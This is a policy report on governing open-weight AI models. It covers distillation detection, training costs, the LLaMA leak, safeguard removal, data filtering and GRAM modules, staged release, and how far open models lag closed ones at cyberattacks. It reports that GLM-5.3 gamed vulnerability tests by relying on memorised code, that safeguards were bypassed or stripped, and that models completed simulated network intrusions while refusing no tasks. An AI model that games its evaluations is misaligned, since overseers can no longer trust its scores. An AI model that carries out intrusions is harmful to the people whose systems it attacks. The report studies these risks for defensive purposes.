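The pattern is hard to recognise because each account can look ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A provider therefore has to find links between accounts, and it will sometimes suspect the wrong people. The researchers who complained about Fable 5's hidden switch to a weaker model had encountered a measure of this kind.

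These defences can make industrial-scale copying slower and more expensive. They are much less likely to catch a start-up that wants a few thousand examples of one skill, and they do not affect anyone who uses an open-weight model as the teacher. A rule against distilling closed models would also leave out open-weight teachers, and that gap grows as open-weight models improve.

### Falling costs and a rising frontier

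Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73. The cost of reaching that score had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

That rate combines better training methods with better and cheaper chips. Comparing runs on the same machine shows the effect of methods alone. In October 2025 nanochat needed up to twelve hours on eight H100s to pass GPT-2, and in January it needed three. By March it needed about two, mainly because Karpathy had switched to a better dataset from Nvidia, according to Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026). A sixfold improvement in five months can't be typical, since the project was new and many of the gains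 came from an older one with similar aims. The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold fall in compute each year, is more plausible over the long run.

If the cost of reproducing Llama 3.1 405B fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year, it would drop from $79 million today to between $1 million and $2 million in four years, which a university could afford. This is an extrapolation, and the lower rate is based on a measurement of a model hundreds of times smaller, but it shows why a limit based on today's costs would not keep small groups out for long.

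Better methods are not helping small groups catch up with the leaders, because the leaders use them too and spend more every year. Anthropic spent a reported $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although this includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

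Suppose methods improve threefold a year, a small laboratory's budget stays the same, and a leading company's budget grows fourfold. With chip prices unchanged, the work each can get done after *t* years grows by

$$\text{small laboratory: } 3^{t} \qquad\qquad \text{leading company: } (3 \times 4)^{t}$$

After two years, the laboratory can do 9 times as much as at the start and the company 144 times as much. The laboratory's models have improved a great deal, but the gap in resources is 16 times as wide. Rising budgets therefore support a rule meant to protect a lead, but a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach gets harder to maintain, because that ability becomes affordable to more people each year whatever the leaders spend.

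### Which projects a rule could observe

| Who | From scratch | From a released model | Who might notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person with up to $15,000 | A GPT-2-class model for under $100, or a weak 7B model | A good 7B assistant, or a model without refusals | A cloud provider, if the chips are rented |
| A university, non-profit or start-up with $100,000 to $25 million | A 7B to 32B model like Olmo 3 | A 32B reasoning model, or a version of a much larger model | Cloud provider, funders, staff |
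| A firm with over $100 million a year for compute | Models like those of MiniMax and Z.ai | Almost anything short of the frontier | Chip makers, cloud providers, investors, stock exchanges |

A government could easily find the firms in the last row, but a compute threshold might still miss their models. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and efficiency, the $27 million that Z.ai spent on final training runs for all the models it released in a year would buy about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for a single model. Today's runs are probably larger.

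Groups like Ai2 choose to be visible. They publish their work and depend on grants, large clusters or public supercomputers. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, training Olmo 3 32B took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a sixth of the EU's threshold but more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

The hobbyist's 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would not trigger even the monitoring in that treaty. This hardly matters, since anyone can download better models. What individuals can do with a released model matters more and is harder to detect. A cloud provider would notice that a customer had rented eight H100s for three weeks, but many harmless customers do the same. The provider might have trouble telling that the customer was training a model, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, as it is when a model serves users. Someone who owned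 the chips would not have a provider. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which is too much for most individuals but not for a small company. The authorities would usually learn about an adapted model only after its maker had published or used it.

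## Whether released weights can be recalled, traced or made safe

Once a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing the model means removing every copy. The best-known attempt came in 2023, after a Meta model's weights leaked.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that it spread quickly online. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to the page where it published the model's code.

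The link led to a torrent, which lets people share files without a central server. People who download a file over BitTorrent also send pieces of it to each other, so it stays available as long as a few of them keep sharing. LLaMA came in four sizes, with about 117 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, the four models come to 235 GB, which takes a little over five hours to download at 100 Mbps.

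Meta pursued the copies it found on well-known sites, and Hugging Face removed some at its request in early March. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub took down 403 repositories (project folders), including the original program and other users' copies of it. The program's author replied that copyright did not cover the material, and GitHub restored the program. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta had taken the matter further.

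In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that anyone in the world could now get LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight". They asked what Meta had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead.

The leak shows how fast weights can spread, but it is a poor test of what a determined government could do. Meta relied on copyright, and people who kept a copy did not risk prison. Meta also soon had little reason to keep enforcing its copyright, because in July 2023 it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

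### Copies and altered versions today

Developers now deliberately publish much stronger models. Casper and colleagues cite three million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b. That figure overstates how many people have a copy, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. But if one download in a thousand left a lasting copy on a new machine, there would be 3,000 more copies every month.

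Many users then publish their own versions. They may quantise a model, fine-tune it, average its weights with those of another model, or just rename it. Some remove the safeguards, which is cheap. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. That is about a third of one per cent of the two million public models that Gomes mentions, although uploaders do not have to label such models. LLM Daily (2026) reported in May that people had used a single tool to make over 3,500 such models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

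### Who can run a copy

Even the largest open-weight model is easy to store. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each and fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Running the model at a useful speed is much harder, because the weights normally have to fit in the chips' own memory, which takes at least eighteen H100s. H100 servers usually have eight chips each, so an operator would need to rent or buy three. The 24 H100s in them cost about $750,000 at 2025 prices.

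The table compares Kimi K3 with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, using the late-November rental price of $2.95 per H100-hour.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Rent per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 10 GB | One gaming card with 16 GB | None needed |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 60 GB | One H100 | $71 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight H100s each | $1,700 |

Cloud providers could therefore stop many people from running Kimi K3 but almost nobody from running gpt-oss-20b. A patient user could run even Kimi K3 without a cloud provider by keeping the weights in a large server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

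Providers may not know what their customers are running. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 as a service knows which model it is. A company that rents out whole machines knows that a customer has 24 chips, but would have to look at the customer's files to identify the model. A rule could require such inspections, but many customers rent machines so that nobody else sees their data.

### What hosting sites have removed

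Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models meant to damage or break into computer systems or to write malicious code. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that other models by the same uploader stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other users had advertised for attacks also remained.

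On this evidence, Hugging Face seems to have reacted more to the uploader's description of the model than to what the model could do. Judging models by their abilities would take far more work. Casper and colleagues note that hosts already struggle to find models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models is expensive.

A stricter policy would also affect legitimate users. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told the publication Transformer that giving such models away carries obvious risks, but he accepts that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities.

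Developers can enforce their licences, but this too has a narrow effect. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that a project that published altered Llama models deleted them from the repositories it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice in May 2026. The project could not delete the copies other people had downloaded, and Meta's licence does not cover other companies' models.

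Hosts have not done much better with image models, even though the harm is easier to recognise. Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reports that the problem extends to images of minors.

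### Banning a model outright

The closest thing to a complete ban on a type of model covers image generators made to produce child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating such material. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

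Because the offence includes possession, it covers a file on a private disk, which a takedown notice does not. The offence also depends on the purpose the model was made or adapted for, so a general image model that people could misuse remains legal and its ordinary users are unaffected.

Banning possession of a language model because it is good at hacking would be harder than banning possession of a generator of child abuse images. Nobody has a legitimate need for such a generator, and police who already investigate people for having the images may find it on the same computer. A model that finds software flaws has many legitimate users, and owning it need not leave any other evidence of a crime. A possession offence seems more workable for a model that someone has deliberately adapted to help make biological weapons. The offence would let prosecutors act before an attack, but police would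 still need some other reason to search the right computer.

### Tracing copies and their descendants

A host can easily recognise an exact copy of a model by comparing the file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, with the hashes of banned files. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so this check misses every quantised or fine-tuned version.

Developers put watermarks, also called fingerprints, into a model so that they can identify it later. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds. Some mark the text as the model generates it, but users who run their own copy can switch this off. More durable ones are part of the weights. For example, a developer can train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. But ordinary changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable.

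Researchers can also trace a model's ancestry without a watermark. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative model still resembles the original. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models by comparing their weights, and they can use statistical tests to determine whether two models were trained independently. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. A host looking only for descendants of one banned model would have a much easier task, because it could compare each new upload with that model alone.

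These comparisons work less well for a model made by merging several others. They can also miss a distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs and may not have similar weights. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could make the comparison harder. Any automatic system would also sometimes flag the wrong uploader.

All these methods require access to the suspected copy. They could help a host find renamed uploads, or help investigators identify a model on a seized computer. They cannot locate a copy on a private machine, because an ordinary weights file does not send data to its developer.

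### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer who cannot recall a model might still be able to make its weights less dangerous. Training the model to refuse requests does not achieve this, because it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers have developed tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make dangerous abilities hard to restore. Casper and colleagues find that when outsiders test these methods, even the best fail within several hundred updates to the weights during further training. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

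In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to stop models from learning dangerous material. They trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. To filter the data, they compiled a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology and flagged any text containing at least two of the terms. This flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

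The strictest filter removed everything it flagged. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. All the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with an existing multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that models could answer by guessing. They also made a harder version that did not show the model the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

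The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best of those later safeguards. This resistance helps ordinary users, who might otherwise disable a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

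The resistance is less impressive when measured by the cost of an attack. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the H100's rental price. It used about 1,800 times fewer tokens than the original training, so a serious group could afford to continue for much longer. Collecting the right text might be harder than paying for the chips, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how hard it would be.

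O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included a relevant passage. Adding "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, helped, but no combination of defences worked against further training and supplied passages together. An attempt to teach the models false biology also failed, and often raised their scores on the test.

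O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds could be useful even without prior knowledge of the subject.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with its own open-weight model. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company reused filters it had developed for GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had apparently made little difference.

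This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Halving a dataset leaves half the documents, and a large model may need only a few of them to learn something. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything related to their topic, along with a good deal of harmless biology. Their test mainly measured recall of facts, while OpenAI's also covered how to troubleshoot experiments, which a model can partly work out from general science. The comparison with o4-mini is also less reliable, because the two models differed in more than their biology data.

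Strict filtering therefore looks like a promising way to withhold specialised facts from a model, although the best evidence comes from models far smaller than those near the frontier. It is less suited to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Removable modules

A filtered model is less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for people it trusts, but this would be very expensive for a frontier model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a way to get both versions from one training run (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

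The method, called GRAM, works as follows:

1. The developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject.
2. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word.
3. Training then updates the virology module but often leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of the new knowledge collects in the module.
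4. After training, the developer can delete the module and most of the model's virology knowledge with it.

Four modules give sixteen possible versions of the model. A developer could offer the complete version to vetted customers through an API and publish the weights without the dangerous modules. AE Studio has publicised Amodei's comment that this research is one of the promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

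Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. When they instead used an "unlearning" method on a finished model, further training brought back almost all the knowledge. GRAM also worked better than filtering the training data when half of it had no subject labels, which matters because developers cannot label trillions of tokens perfectly.

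In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the virology module left larger models further behind intact models of the same size. But even with the module deleted, larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones. A regulator would care more about this absolute ability than about the widening gap, so the gap is less reassuring.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from general knowledge. The LessWrong post *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

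Even perfect separation would disadvantage defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse real attack code during the July intrusion. A version without cybersecurity knowledge would have been much less useful, and the company would have needed a vetted account with a closed provider instead.

### Testing and staged release

Developers can learn more about the risk before release by modifying a model themselves and testing the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training private versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the level of danger that the company classes as "High".

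Few other developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss reported tests of deliberately modified versions. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies. The developers may have done some of this without documenting it, and practices may have improved since the survey's cut-off in October 2025.

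A bad test result is most useful while the developer can still keep the weights private. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a limited group or as a hosted service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing its weights. In August 2026, Meta promised to publish the weights of the previously closed Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

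In the first stage of a release, the developer should keep the weights on its own servers. LLaMA's weights were first given only to a limited group, and they leaked within a week. Hosting the model avoids that problem, but the developer mostly sees how people use it with its safeguards on. Casper and colleagues suggest also letting outsiders fine-tune the hosted model with few restrictions on their data, so that the developer sees the kinds of misuse that would follow a full release.

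Developers have technical ways to release only part of a model, but none is ready to replace an API. A developer could publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its own servers, but users would have to wait for the two parts to communicate, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish encrypted weights and keep control of the inputs, but current methods only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

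A hosted stage therefore seems the most practical precaution for a model near the frontier, but it helps only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. Eleven days leave little time for outside testing, and a company that has announced a release date for the weights has a strong incentive to keep to it.

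## How soon open models match closed ones, and what a delay is worth

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, so restricting a dangerous ability usually means delaying when anyone can download it. A delay is useful only if it lasts long enough for people to prepare and if those people can use the better models in the meantime. Recent estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones range from two to seven months.

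### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding the earliest closed model that matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI.

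| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag as published | Lag when the weights came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | 175 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | about 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |

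A published lag can include time since the open model's release. The 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI likewise counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The lag at release matters more to anyone preparing for an attack, because it measures how long the ability was available only in closed models.

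Even this may understate the head start, because Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. A developer may have had an equally good model in private or given it to selected defenders first. The lag at release varies without a clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a compiled program apart, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to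 ten months.

A lag in months does not show how far apart the models are in ability, which depends on how fast the closed ones are improving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, a closed model that is four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about two to three times as long:

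$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8 \qquad\qquad 2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8$$

The closed models released in April improved faster than this, so the difference in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

### One model can have several gaps

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general ability. On 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But it was much weaker at hacking. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit). The test uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged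 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

CAISI describes these results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits.

GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its general ability as equal to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber ability as equal to that of one from February 2026. A government that wants to know when an open model will have a particular dangerous ability has to test for that ability, because a general index can suggest a date that is too early or too late.

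### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could build a complete working attack on its own, so the company gave it only to selected organisations. Digital Today reports that when AISI tested it on the 32-step network, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network was easier than a real target because nobody was defending it and the model started with access.

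Many existing tests were too easy to show how much better Mythos Preview was than its rivals. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored close to the maximum on them, and that the difference became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitBench. Tests that are too easy can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

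Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. For attackers, the relevant gap is therefore about 143 days, a little under five months. Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview by then depends on the test.

| Tester | What the test measures | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
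| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Epoch AI | Index of cyber ability | 160 | Mythos Preview: 165 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on different scenarios |

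eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the 54.4% is an average that pools what the model achieved across three revisions of each task and includes partial progress. It is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 12%.

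AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it around four months behind leading American systems. That gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate when both are measured from about the same date.

The security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. In the three attacks it completed at least once, it used access to one application to reach internal services, moved between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. It refused none of the 13 tasks. Completing an attack at least once is a weak test, but an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success, unless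 the failures alert the defender.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, but this would not help it find a flaw that had always been there. Closed models do this too, so the finding casts doubt on the absolute scores more than on the gap between open and closed models.

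*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers or governments regard an open-weight rival as dangerous. But Irregular's finding that the model refused nothing and Z.ai's own scores for its hacking ability also support that view. The bypass rate matters less than it seems to, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals.

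### Why the next release is hard to predict

GLM-5.3 scored more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% on ExploitBench, although Z.ai had not changed the base model. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the ability appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning, and that Z.ai had not trained the model specifically for cybersecurity. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). So a low hacking score for one release is weak evidence that the next, which may be only two months away, will also score low.

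Moonshot similarly appears to have made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3's base model much more reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI found in December that on three new simulated networks the model performed comparably to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

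These networks had basic defences such as real-time antivirus. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and neither could complete the hardest network. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out, which is close to the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Reducing the model's skill at writing exploits may have left its other hacking skills largely intact.

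### How defenders used the head start

The organisations that received Mythos Preview got it through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the project enabled trusted defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. These companies' products run on so many machines that a small group of defenders could protect many people.

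The choice of members also left gaps. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have such tools too, Baptista and Chen report. When it announced GLM-5.3, it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said its own tests had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Those flaws had remained through the months when only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview. If the programme had included more defenders, they might have found some of the flaws before attackers could use GLM-5.3 to look for them.

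Both companies' totals count flaws found rather than flaws fixed, so they don't measure how much safer software became. A fix can even help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before they send the finished update to users. In between, anyone can read the correction, work out the flaw, and attack machines that still have it.

Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this interval. In a controlled experiment, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so even a short wait for an update could expose many people. Developers could therefore also use a head start to change how they release fixes, for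 instance by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would help protect users from flaws nobody has found yet.

### What happened in real attacks

Criminals may not change their methods even when AI models succeed in tests. In September, the security analyst Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out some parts of attacks. But he had not seen a rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws. Criminals could still make money from flaws that were years old, so they had little reason to look for new ones.

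The following month, which people called "Black October", brought an unusual number of critical vulnerability disclosures. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, although Lambert had earlier called fears about open weights misguided. He thought the strain on emergency responders was probably a sign that more people were working to fix the internet. But disclosures are not attacks, and defenders using closed models could produce a wave of them as easily as anyone using open ones.

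It is hard to tell how much open-weight models contribute to real attacks. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, no provider has records of its use, and investigators may have to identify the model from traces on the victim's machines, if they can at all. Known cases will therefore tend to underrepresent attacks that used open-weight models relative to those that used hosted ones. The absence of a clear rise by September is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because its weights had been available for only a few weeks.

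### Why five months is worth more in some fields than in others

The value of a delay depends on how long defenders need. Suppose they start preparing when the first closed model gains a dangerous ability and finish after *D* months. If attackers had the ability from the beginning, everyone would be exposed for *D* months. If attackers get it only after *L* months, the exposure shrinks by

$$\text{months of exposure avoided} = \min(D, L)$$

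The table uses a delay of five months and invented but reasonable preparation times.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure avoided | Exposure left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A software company fixes a flaw and ships an update | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| A hospital replaces equipment that it cannot easily update | 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| A country builds up defences against engineered viruses | 36 months | 5 months | 31 months |

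Software companies can finish their work before the open model arrives if they have access to the closed one. They have to repeat it for each new closed model, but a steady five-month lag lets them stay ahead. The same delay only partly protects hospitals and other organisations with old equipment.

Five months would be far too short to prepare defences against biological threats. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took about eleven months, and researchers cannot start on a vaccine for an engineered virus until they know what the virus is. Before then, a government can prepare only general defences, such as DNA screening and respirators, which take years to build up.

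A short delay still has some value in biology. It removes five months of exposure in the table's third case, compared with two in the first. If a pandemic could kill millions of people, avoiding five months of that risk could be worth more than fully protecting a software product. But governments that rely on delay in biology would need one that lasts years, or would have to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models altogether. The lag in cybersecurity may not be a good guide to how long they would have, because AISI cautions that its results cannot be extended to other abilities.

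### How to tell whether a delay paid for itself

The number of flaws that Glasswing's members found is a poor measure of what the delay achieved, since they would have found some of them anyway and may not have fixed them all. A better test would use the open-weight model itself:

1. Collect the versions of important software that people were using when the closed model appeared, and the versions they were using when the comparable open weights came out.
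2. Let the open-weight model attack both sets with the same budget, and count the working exploits.
3. Do the same for similar software whose developers did not have early access to the closed model.
4. Compare how much the number of exploits fell in each group.

Suppose the open model could break 100 products in each group in April. By late August it could break 40 in the group with early access and 80 in the other. Ordinary patching would explain a fall of 20, and early access a further 40. The comparison would be imperfect because companies like Google and Microsoft have larger security teams than most and would probably have improved faster anyway. Researchers could partly correct for that by comparing how fast each group fixed flaws before April. They should also test the software people actually have installed, since some users will not have received the updates.

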